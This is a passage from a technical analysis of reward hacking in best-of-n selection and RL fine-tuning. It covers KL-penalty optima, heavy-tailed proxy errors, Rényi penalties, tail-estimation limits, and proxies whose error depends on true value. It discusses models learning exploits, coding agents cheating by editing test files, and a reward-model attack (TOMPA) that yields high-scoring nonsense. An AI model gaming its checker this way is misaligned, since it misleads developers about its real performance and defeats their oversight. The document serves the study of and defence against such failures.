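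The puzzle experiments separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of sample size. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split one training budget into one, two, four or eight runs, each starting from the original model. The new behaviour took hold in at least one run for 9, 7, 5 and 3 of ten seeds respectively. It took hold less often with more runs because each restart discarded the progress made through earlier successes. Counting rollouts would not have revealed this difference, since the total number of attempts was the same every time.

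### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β toward a starting distribution π<sub>0</sub>, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,U(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total, so U(y) − β log(π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

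where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose all outputs score the same except one exploit, which scores 1 point more, and β is 0.05. The exploit's probability relative to the other outputs is multiplied by e<sup>20</sup>, or about 4.9 × 10<sup>8</sup>. If it starts with probability 10<sup>−8</sup>, it becomes about 4.9 times as likely as all other outputs combined, which gives it a probability of 83%. Best-of-1,000 could raise the same starting probability to at most 10<sup>−5</sup>. By the definition above, the effective number of candidates for this exploit is about 180 million.

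Small changes in β matter a great deal because it sits in an exponent.

| β | Factor for a 1-point advantage | Final probability, starting from 10<sup>−8</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.022% |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 83% |
| 0.04 | 7.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | about 10<sup>434</sup> | practically 100% |

The same difficulty arises in a proof in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026). When the estimated score is too high in a region with tiny probability under the original distribution, the KL-penalized policy concentrates there, so a small average error under that distribution doesn't guarantee a good result. With scores between −1 and 1, the general upper bound on the ratio of the policy's probability to the original probability is e<sup>2/β</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> at β = 0.05.

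The example also assumes that no honest output earns the top score. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that two outputs with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other at the optimum. If the starting model solves the task honestly 10% of the time and the checker gives honest solutions the same score as the exploit, both become about ten times more likely, and the exploit ends at only about 10<sup>−7</sup>. The same exploit can still dominate on tasks the model can't do, so testers should count candidates separately for the hardest tasks.

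### Why training may never reach the optimum

The formula describes where training would end if it found the best policy. Reinforcement learning updates a model on sampled outputs, so it cannot directly reward an exploit that the model never samples. At a constant rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, the exploit in the example has a 0.2% chance of appearing in the *K2-Horizon* tool-use run. Even among 49 million rollouts, the chance is only 39%. This is the strongest argument for limited search, and it applies to training as well as to best-of-n.

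The puzzle experiments strengthen the argument because one success was usually not enough for a run to learn a new action. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used a simple form of GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. The model can learn a new action from a group only if some attempt uses it and wins. The researchers used the starting model to calculate the expected number of such groups in each run. An expected number of about 10 gave a one-in-ten chance that the run would learn the action, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave a nine-in-ten chance.

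When the action was too rare, training suppressed it. None of 90 runs learned to switch tools when the pretraining games showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer. In those runs, training kept rewarding the familiar tool and cut the small probability the model had given the alternative by between a quarter and a half. If the threshold of 35 carried over to exploits in large models, an exploit with a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> would need about 3.5 billion rollouts for even odds, about 70 times the largest run in the table of recipes.

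It is unknown whether the threshold of 35 successes applies elsewhere. The researchers say the figure is specific to their setting, where the models had at most 85 million parameters and played in a templated language. Lower learning rates doubled or tripled it. The threshold also protects only against rare exploits. In the tool-use run, anything the model does once in 6,000 rollouts would be expected to produce 35 successes, and many of the measured cheating rates in coding agents are well above that. A larger budget can also allow models to learn rarer actions. When the researchers multiplied the budget by four to eight, models in 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that those in earlier runs had missed.

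The most serious weakness in this defence is generalization. In runs where the model learned to switch tools, it usually learned to switch for every obstacle, including ones where it had hardly tried the alternative. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. If a language model learns a general habit of satisfying the checker by any means, it might then use a severe exploit that it never sampled in training. The relevant starting rate may therefore be that of the broad habit, which is far higher than that of any one severe exploit.

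Li and colleagues tested more directly how training on one prompt affects others. They trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. At first, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training in their main experiment reduced this share to 2.5%, because the model was penalized for giving that answer on the other 63. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share stayed near its starting level in the main experiment and rose by 66 percentage points under GRPO. Giving every problem its own copy of the model removed the dependence between problems.

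Rollouts on prompts where a trick works therefore make the trick more likely, while rollouts on prompts where it fails may make it less likely. A method of editing test files that works across the whole training set is more likely to become common than an accidental loophole in one test file.

### KL penalties in current recipes

Many recent recipes have no penalty. *K2-Horizon* used none for any of the five specialist models it trained with reinforcement learning before merging them. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because two copies of the model, one to train and one for comparison, would not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *NebulaExp-8B* got average scores of 60.24 with the penalty and 60.07 without it. Its developers concluded that the penalty wasn't critical but kept it in the final run.

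Where a penalty is still used, it is often weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a coefficient of 0.001 for one of its 32-billion-parameter runs. Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare, because rewards have different scales and some programs average the penalty over the tokens of an answer. With a 1-point advantage and a penalty on whole answers, as in the formula above, the optimum at 0.001 would favour an exploit with a starting probability as low as 10<sup>−434</sup>. Training doesn't find every exploit down to that probability, so people might credit the penalty for preventing exploits that training misses because sampling is limited.

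The model from which distance is measured can also change during training. The same DeepSeek run replaced this comparison model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, or every 204,800 rollouts. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counts the distance already covered. Even with β at 0.2, where the largest factor for a 1-point advantage is 148, four such periods could multiply an exploit's relative weight by 148<sup>4</sup>, or 4.9 × 10<sup>8</sup>, the same as one period with β at 0.05. In some experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance only from the model that generated the latest batch. This penalty kept training stable, and GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse, but it sets no fixed limit on the distance from the starting model.

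A KL penalty may also fail to keep training stable. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a run with a KL coefficient of 0.001 in which the reward fell to zero around step 900. Its authors believe that the penalty limits how far the model moves on average but does not limit single large updates.

### How much KL best-of-n and reinforcement learning spend

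A training run's KL divergence is easy to log, but it can't be converted into an equivalent number of draws. An early experiment showed why. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

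Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. Even with 60,000 draws, best-of-n reaches only about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's model, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a run that reaches 1 nat after 100 steps would reach about 100 nats after 1,000. A later paper, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), cites other work in which best-of-n often gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

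Much of the KL in a training run may come from changes of style or wording that affect neither the proxy score nor true value. Gao and colleagues also warned of the opposite case, where a small, well-aimed change alters behaviour substantially but adds little KL. Someone who treats 10 nats of reinforcement learning as equivalent to 60,000 draws may therefore overestimate the ordinary improvement and underestimate the growth of a particular exploit. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores rather than equal KL.

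### Limiting the effective number

The simplest limit is a fixed budget for draws per request, rollouts and compared runs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. It finds that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K passes log M, up to a constant factor, more optimization brings no further gain. Below that point, the square root makes restraint fairly cheap. Cutting best-of-10,000 to best-of-100 reduces K from 8.2 to 3.6 nats and gives up about a third of the gain, while the expected number of exploits among the candidates falls a hundredfold.

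Some of the training budget may be wasted. The success rate of the *K2-Horizon* search model rose from 55.4% to 61.8% but was flat after step 20 of 40, so stopping there would have halved the rollouts with almost no loss in performance. But the office-work model improved by 11 points over its run, and capping it early would have produced a weaker product. A budget also has to cover restarts and comparisons between runs, because otherwise developers can continue the search through those.

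Early stopping ends a run when true value begins to fall. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping: it made the true score settle sooner but didn't improve it at any given KL. To stop at the right time, developers need a measure of true value that isn't used in training, such as expert review or hidden tests, which are expensive. They also need to check often. An exploit that starts in 10<sup>−8</sup> of outputs and doubles every ten steps takes about 200 steps to reach 1%, the rate that a sample of 300 outputs with no exploits can rule out. It then needs fewer than 70 more steps to appear in nearly all outputs.

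A strong KL penalty can also make a model less accurate. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, training without a penalty suppressed the wrong answers. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned them to their original share and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the model close to a starting point that was worse than the model trained without a penalty.

Limiting probability ratios deals with rare exploits more directly. The Rényi family runs from KL to the logarithm of the largest ratio, and its higher orders give more weight to large ratios. If a developer allows 2.77 nats (the logarithm of 16) under each measure, the highest possible final probability of an exploit that starts at one in a million differs greatly between measures.

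| Measure limited to 2.77 nats | Highest final probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 24% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.4% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.0016% |

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, higher-order penalties kept the proxy score closer to an independent measure of quality than a KL penalty did. Higher-order penalties differ from the ratio limits already common in training code. *K2-Horizon*, for example, caps a ratio at 2, but the cap applies to the weight of each token in an update and corrects for slightly outdated samples. A whole answer can still become far more likely, since even a 1% increase in the probability of each token makes an answer of 1,000 tokens about 21,000 times as likely.

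A true cap has to cover the whole answer and compare it with the original model, so developers have to keep that model in memory throughout training. The cap also limits good answers as much as exploits. With a cap of 16, a correct solution that the original model finds once in a thousand attempts can never exceed 1.6% of the trained model's outputs, yet developers use reinforcement learning largely to make such solutions common.

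## Checking the tail of the error

If a search is large enough that its candidates probably include exploits, a defender has to show that the highest-scoring candidate still tends to be good. Condition 1, which requires errors to become rare quickly as they get larger, is part of that argument. Most of the mathematics on this condition assumes that error is independent of true value, so the result of strong selection depends only on the tails.

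### Selecting for a very high score

Thomas and Kwa treat optimization as conditioning. They take an output from the proposal distribution, suppose its proxy score is at least t, and calculate its expected true value as t grows. In a technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, they prove one favourable and one unfavourable theorem. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

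The favourable theorem applies when true value has no upper limit and the tail of the error satisfies

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(X > t+1)}{\Pr(X > t)} = 0.$$

Expected true value then rises without limit as t grows. Normal errors meet this requirement. Exponential errors are light-tailed by the usual definition but do not meet it, because the ratio stays constant. If an exponential error has a mean of 1 and true value is normal with a standard deviation of 2, expected true value levels off at 4.

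The unfavourable theorem needs the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The sum of two such errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does, because a large sum nearly always comes from a single large term. The tail of true value must also be lighter by more than a linear factor, which means that for some p > 1

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{t^p \Pr(V > t)}{\Pr(X > t)} = 0.$$

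Expected true value then returns to the average of an unselected output. Tails of 1/x⁵ for true value and 1/x³ for error meet the condition, but tails of 1/x<sup>3.5</sup> and 1/x³ are too close for the theorem to apply. If true value has the heavier tail by the same margin, very high scores come almost entirely from true value.

Thomas and Kwa also proved that selection can't do worse on average than a random draw when error and true value are independent. For any fixed error x, V + x exceeds t exactly when V exceeds t − x, and setting a minimum on V can't lower its average. Heavy tails alone can therefore erase the benefit of a search, but the average result can be worse than no search only if the error depends on true value.

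### Why the tail makes such a difference

Only about 1% of normal draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Each further unit reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so a very high score is most likely to be split between value and error. With a tail of 1/x³, by contrast, 97% of the errors above 100 are also above 101. Once an error is that large, a further unit barely reduces the probability, so one error can easily account for the whole score.

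When both quantities are normal with mean zero, expected true value is a fixed share of the score. If V has a standard deviation of 2 and X has a standard deviation of 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u = \frac{4}{4+1}\,u = 0.8u.$$

The best of 1,000 draws typically scores about 7.2 and has an expected true value of about 5.8. The best of a million typically scores about 10.8 and has an expected true value of about 8.6. If the standard deviations are swapped, the score is mostly noise, but expected true value still rises by 0.2 for each point of score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes such a proxy as inefficient but not doomed.

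The next table keeps the same true value and changes the error. The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a tail that falls as 1/x³ and a standard deviation of 1.73, so the table also includes a normal error with the same standard deviation.

| Proxy score | Expected V, normal error, s.d. 1 | Expected V, normal error, s.d. 1.73 | Expected V, Student t error, s.d. 1.73 | Draws needed to reach the score with Student t error |
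|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | about 80 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.1 | about 700 |
| 20 | 16 | 11 | 0.8 | about 7,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 57 | 0.2 | about 900,000 |

At a score of 6, the two errors of equal size give almost the same result, and a search needs about 80 draws to reach that score with either. With the heavy-tailed error, though, expected true value peaks near that score, and by a million draws nearly all the benefit of selection is gone.

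These results support the objection at small budgets. A defender needs to know which of the two error distributions is correct before drawing a million candidates, but not before drawing sixteen.

### When true value has an upper limit

The favourable theorem needs a true value that can grow forever, but many tasks have a best possible result, such as a correct answer. In that case, the outcome follows the three-way split that Gui and colleagues proved for independent errors, and a single number decides between the three. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the tail. As the score grows, expected true value approaches

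$$m(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda V}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]}.$$

For normal errors, λ is infinite, and expected true value approaches the best possible outcome. For Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, λ is a positive constant, and expected true value reaches a plateau. For heavier tails, λ is zero, and expected true value approaches m(0), the unselected average.

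The plateau is lower when the errors are larger. In the earlier example with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, Laplace errors with a scale of 0.5 lead to a good output 88% of the time. With a scale of 2, this falls to 62%, and drawing more candidates can't raise it.

Gui and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 512 candidates, using 20,000 candidate sets for each setting. In the main series, true value was uniformly distributed between about −1.73 and 1.73, and they tested six levels of correlation between true value and score, from 0.5 to 0.95.

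| Error distribution | Average true value as N rises to 512 |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rose throughout |
| Laplace | Levelled off, with no supported decline |
| Student t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Rose, then fell, at all six correlations |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | Near the border between rising and falling |
| Student t, 30 degrees of freedom | Rose throughout |

The last row shows that a finite test can miss a heavy tail. A Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, so its curve must eventually fall back to the average, but the fall happens beyond 512 draws. The remaining benefit shrinks roughly as N<sup>−1/ν</sup>, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512, that factor is 0.81 for ν = 30 and 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

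A more accurate scorer delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. In a separate calculation with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the best number of draws was 5 for 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3, and 22 to 24 for 5. Sixteen draws can therefore be slightly too many when the tail is very heavy, although the independence result implies that they still can't do worse than a single draw.

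*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about tails through extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Best-of-n returns a correct answer when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With many candidates, both of these top scores depend almost entirely on the upper tails of the two groups' score distributions.

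### How a KL penalty fails under heavy tails

Developers use a KL penalty to try to keep a model close to outputs that the scorer judges accurately. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit. The theorem doesn't require independence, only that the score depend on the finished text and that each step of writing add a token, as is normal when developers train language models on a reward model's ratings.

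Their proof raises the probability of the outputs that score above some very high level t. Suppose that scores have the Pareto tail 1/x² and that t is a million, so the starting model exceeds t once in 10<sup>12</sup> outputs. A new policy does so once in 100,000 outputs and is otherwise unchanged. Outputs above t score 2 million on average, so the average score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is

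$$10^{-5}\log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}} - 10^{-5} \approx 0.00015 \text{ nats}.$$

Raising t to a billion, and making those outputs a thousand times rarer in the new policy, gives the same rise of 20 with a KL divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. A policy can make the divergence arbitrarily small, with the same rise, by going further out into the tail.

This doesn't work with an exponential tail. Raising the average by about 10 in the same way takes about 10 nats, and choosing a higher t doesn't reduce that amount, because the outputs become rarer as fast as their scores rise.

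If true value is light-tailed, a very small KL divergence also keeps its average close to the starting value. The developer then sees a very high average score, a tiny KL divergence and no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent of true value and as light-tailed as the normal distribution, the penalty works as intended, and in their model relaxing it raises expected true value without limit.

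Best-of-n avoids the problem because it can make any output at most n times as likely. In the Pareto example, the new policy made the extreme outputs ten million times as likely. Best-of-16 can make them at most sixteen times as likely, which adds about 0.00003 to the average score. A KL penalty sets no such limit on how much more likely a rare output can become.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and score would both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed target. A policy trained this way can raise its score by making good answers better, by exploiting errors more often, or by exploiting larger errors. Only the last of these can continue without more KL, so they expect true value to end up near its starting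 level. The theorem removes a guarantee that developers might have relied on, but training may never sample an output as rare as one in 10<sup>12</sup>.

### Rényi penalties as a repair

Zhang and colleagues study how much of this can be repaired for distributions that lie between the normal and the power law. They call a quantity sub-Weibull with parameter θ if, for some constant K,

$$\Pr(|X| \ge t) \le 2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}.$$

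Normal tails correspond to θ = 2 and exponential tails to θ = 1, and any θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The largest of n draws then grows at most in proportion to (log n)<sup>1/θ</sup>, and for a Weibull distribution it grows exactly that fast. Leaving out constant factors, the growth looks like this:

| Draws n | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 48 |
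| 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 191 |

Best-of-n also has this limit, so the average score can't grow without bound as it can under a KL penalty. But going from 16 draws to a million roughly doubles the largest error under normal tails and multiplies it by 25 when θ is 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues show why KL is the wrong measure here by describing a selector that picks the largest of n draws with probability c/log n and otherwise picks one at random. The KL-based measure of how much the selector depends on the scores stays bounded as n grows. But when θ is below 1, the average selected value grows without limit, because the largest draw grows faster than the chance of picking it shrinks.

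Their repair replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order α greater than 1:

$$D_\alpha(P \parallel Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log\sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Raising the probability ratio to a power makes the divergence large when a policy hugely increases the probability of a rare output. The policy in the Pareto example has a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, but its divergence at order 2 is 4.6 nats. Moving the threshold to a billion doesn't change the order-2 figure.

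A Rényi limit also changes the form of the best policy. Each output's probability grows as a power of the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially with its score as under a KL penalty, and outputs below the threshold get zero probability. At order 2 the growth is linear, so an output that exceeds the threshold by ten times as much as another gets only ten times the boost.

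Zhang and colleagues proved that for sub-Weibull scores, a fixed Rényi budget puts a finite limit on how far the average score can rise. Power-law tails are heavier than any sub-Weibull tail, so this guarantee doesn't cover the Pareto case. Hölder's inequality still gives a finite limit for a tail of 1/x², provided the Rényi order is above 2. Neither limit shows that true value improves, because each only bounds the average score.

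Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and judged the quality of the results with a stronger one. To make the training scores heavy-tailed, they raised them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. The stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

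The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would not have changed any of best-of-n's choices. It ruined the KL-penalized runs because their training uses the size of a score as well as its rank. A tail measured from scores alone is therefore more informative about training than about best-of-n, where the result depends on how good the top-ranked outputs are.

### Measurements on real reward models

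In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, both small by current standards. They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the evidence was somewhat ambiguous, though still consistent with light tails.

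The chat model Llama 7B-chat then generated 16,000 short texts, and Starling's scores for these looked approximately normal. This test is more relevant because real searches start from a language model rather than from random tokens.

Sampling can't reach far into the tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran the gradient-based search described earlier, which found no dramatic exploit. A policy that used the best sequence from that search 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and use 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a much smaller gain per nat than ordinary selection gives. But they did not search the whole space and could not rule out a much higher-scoring sequence.

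These tests measured the proxy score, not the error. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed score as a strong sign of a light-tailed error, because it would be unusual for value and error both to have heavy tails while their sum does not. They also note that other researchers had seen true value fall as optimization increased, which could not happen if the error were both light-tailed and independent of value. They suspect that the independence assumption fails.

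*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Zhou studied a toxicity classifier rather than a reward model, but the statistical problem is the same. The goal is to estimate the tail index ξ, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential or normal ones, and negative when there is a hard upper limit. Analysts usually estimate it by fitting a curve to the scores above a high threshold.

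In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold, but it had passed the usual test of whether the curve fits the data. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold per model, or about 31,400 outputs per model if the threshold is set at the top 5%.

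The standard error of the estimated tail index ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. If the true index is near zero, the uncertainty from a sample like Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 outputs depends heavily on the threshold, because a higher threshold leaves fewer scores to estimate from.

| Part of the distribution used | Scores above the threshold | Approximate 95% margin for ξ |
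|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 800 | ±0.07 |
| Top 1% | 160 | ±0.15 |
| Top 0.1% | 16 | ±0.49 |

A search with 1,000 draws depends on the top 0.1%, where sixteen scores are too few to tell a normal tail from a heavy one. The estimate from the top 5% is much more precise, but it applies to the top 0.1% only if the tail has the same shape there.

Optimization can also create a heavy tail that was absent at the start. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model with an attack called TOMPA, which feeds token sequences directly to a reward model, in this case a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, and searches for patterns that earn abnormally high scores, even if the text is nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed an upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's, and ratings from an independent reward model rose and then fell. A Rényi penalty of order 4 reduced the excess in the tail.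 The attack is artificial because it hides the user's prompt from the reward model, but it shows that light tails in the starting model's outputs may not last through training.

Yano and colleagues report that scores from real reward models fit their theory of competing tails. A fit over the sampled range is useful for budgets within it, but doesn't show what the tail looks like beyond that range.

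### What bounded scores change

Many proxies have a fixed range, such as the share of tests passed or a rating from 0 to 1, and for these the runaway under a KL penalty disappears. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of d nats can change the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most √(d/2). The 0.00015 nats that produced a 20-point gain in the Pareto example could change the average of such a score by less than 0.01.

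This limit applies only to quantities with a fixed range. If harm has no upper limit, a rare output can still do great damage even though its score is capped at 1.

Converting an unbounded score to a bounded one may discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In Atari games, however, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1 without much trouble. A conversion that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which output best-of-n selects.

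Bounded scores also produce ties at the top. Suppose that 5% of a coding model's outputs pass every test honestly and 0.1% pass by cheating. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking returns a cheat at most 2% of the time, however many candidates it draws, because cheats and honest solutions get the same score. But on an impossible task, every perfect score comes from cheating. The result therefore depends on the mix of outputs at the maximum score, which a tail index doesn't describe.

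A bounded score can look heavy-tailed when it isn't. Zhou's classifier reported toxicity as a probability between 0 and 1, and the fitted tail index was between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. Most of those fits failed a standard check, partly because scores had clustered near 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light.

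*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum of a bounded score. It models the chance that a response comes within u of the top score as u<sup>1/κ</sup>, and calls the tail heavy when κ is large. With κ = 5, about 40% of responses lie within 0.01 of the maximum, while with κ = 0.5 only one in 10,000 does. The method estimates κ for each prompt, then behaves much like best-of-n when top scores are rare and more cautiously when they are common. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. These results support adapting the selection rule to the scores, but κ doesn't measure how quickly large errors become rare.

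### What no sample can certify

Every test of the tail can miss faults too rare to appear in its sample, and better statistics can't fix this. Suppose the scorer works perfectly except in the top fraction δ of the ranking. A search with n draws returns an output from that region with probability 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>, which is tiny when n is far below 1/δ and close to 1 when n is far above it. Likewise, a test with m outputs will probably include none from the faulty region if m is well below 1/δ.

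Suppose a tester draws 16,000 outputs, as Kwa and colleagues did, compares each score with the output's true value, and finds no fault. By the rule of three, a fault could still affect up to 0.019% of outputs, at 95% confidence. The faulty outputs could be the ones with the highest scores, so if the tester checks m outputs and a search picks the highest-scoring of n, the chance that it picks a faulty one can be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>n/m</sup>.

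| Draws n | Largest chance of returning a faulty output, after 16,000 clean outputs |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 4,000 | 53% |
| 16,000 | 95% |

The calculation makes no assumption about tails. For best-of-16, the tester can accept the result without knowing whether the errors are normal or Pareto, because the search hardly ever reaches the part of the distribution where the two differ. This is the strongest form of the objection under condition 1. But with 16,000 draws, a clean test of the same size guarantees almost nothing.

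Gui and colleagues proved a sharper version. For any scorer and any number of draws K, there is another scorer whose best-of-n results are almost identical up to K draws but eventually return to the average of an unselected output. A curve that is still rising at the end of a test therefore can't rule out a later fall. A small share of outputs with heavy-tailed errors is enough to cause one. If errors are normal except on one output in 100,000, where they follow a power law, a sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of containing no such output. A search with a million draws will almost certainly include several.

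Researchers who predict the results of large searches from small samples have to fill this gap with an assumption. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes that the upper tail of the scores is normal, estimates its mean and spread from the highest scores in a sample, and extrapolates to larger budgets. Yano and colleagues fit one normal distribution to the scores of correct answers and another to those of wrong answers to decide when to stop drawing. Both methods may work well close to the sampled range, but far beyond it the assumed distribution determines the prediction. The best of a million draws typically lies 4.8 standard deviations above the mean if scores are normal, but about 67 if they follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

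A defender who wants to avoid any such assumption has to rely on the rule of three. The rule requires labelling 4,800 clean outputs for best-of-16, which is manageable, but about 61 million for a training run with 204,800 rollouts.

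## Checking whether the error is independent of true value

Proving that the error has a light tail would not be enough to support the selection claim, because the favourable theorems also assume condition 2, that the error has the same distribution at every true value. Kwa and colleagues warn that the obvious ways to weaken this assumption make the theorem false.

### An unbiased proxy with light tails that still fails

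Their counterexample starts with a normally distributed true value V, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero. The proxy is right on average at every true value, and no part of the error has a heavy tail.

Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. Among outputs that score above 4, those worth between −1 and 1 that received a large error are about 575 times as common as those worth more than 4. The next table gives the average true value of outputs that score above a threshold; random outputs average 0. The second column shows the results when the same error is spread over all outputs, and the last shows the results when it is moved to outputs worth less than −1.

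| Score above | Error on all outputs | Error only where V is between −1 and 1 | Error only where V is below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.36 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 | −1.2 |
| Limit | no upper limit | 1 | −1 |

Kwa and colleagues give the limit in the third column as 0, but it is 1. The error has the same spread throughout the noisy region, so selecting for a very high score still favours the best outputs there, which are worth just under 1. Their point still holds, because true value stays below a fixed ceiling, whereas with independent error it would grow without limit. The proxy in the second column is less accurate overall than the one in the third, since it also makes errors on outputs that the third column's proxy scores perfectly, but strong selection reaches higher true value with it.

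The last column is worse still. It is a solution to an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* on constructing an unbiased proxy under which an optimized plan is worse than a random one. The average true value also falls abruptly, from 0.5 at a score of 3, which takes about 290 draws to reach, to −1.0 at a score of 4, which takes about 1,800.

### Why spread matters more than quality at the top

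Suppose that the error on an output of value v is normal with standard deviation σ(v). Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability density of a score s is then

$$-\frac{(s-v)^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} - \log\sigma(v) = -\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} + \frac{s\,v}{\sigma(v)^2} - \frac{v^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} - \log\sigma(v).$$

The first term on the right grows with the square of the score and depends on the output only through the spread of its error. True value first appears in the second term, which grows only in proportion to the score. If the spread is the same for all outputs, the first term cancels and the outputs with the highest true value win. If the spread varies, the outputs with the widest spread win at high enough scores, regardless of their true value.

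Gui and colleagues proved that if the true value is bounded and the error's spread is largest at a single true value, best-of-n approaches that value as n grows. So when the widest errors fall on bad outputs, best-of-n ends up doing worse than a random choice, even though every error is normally distributed.

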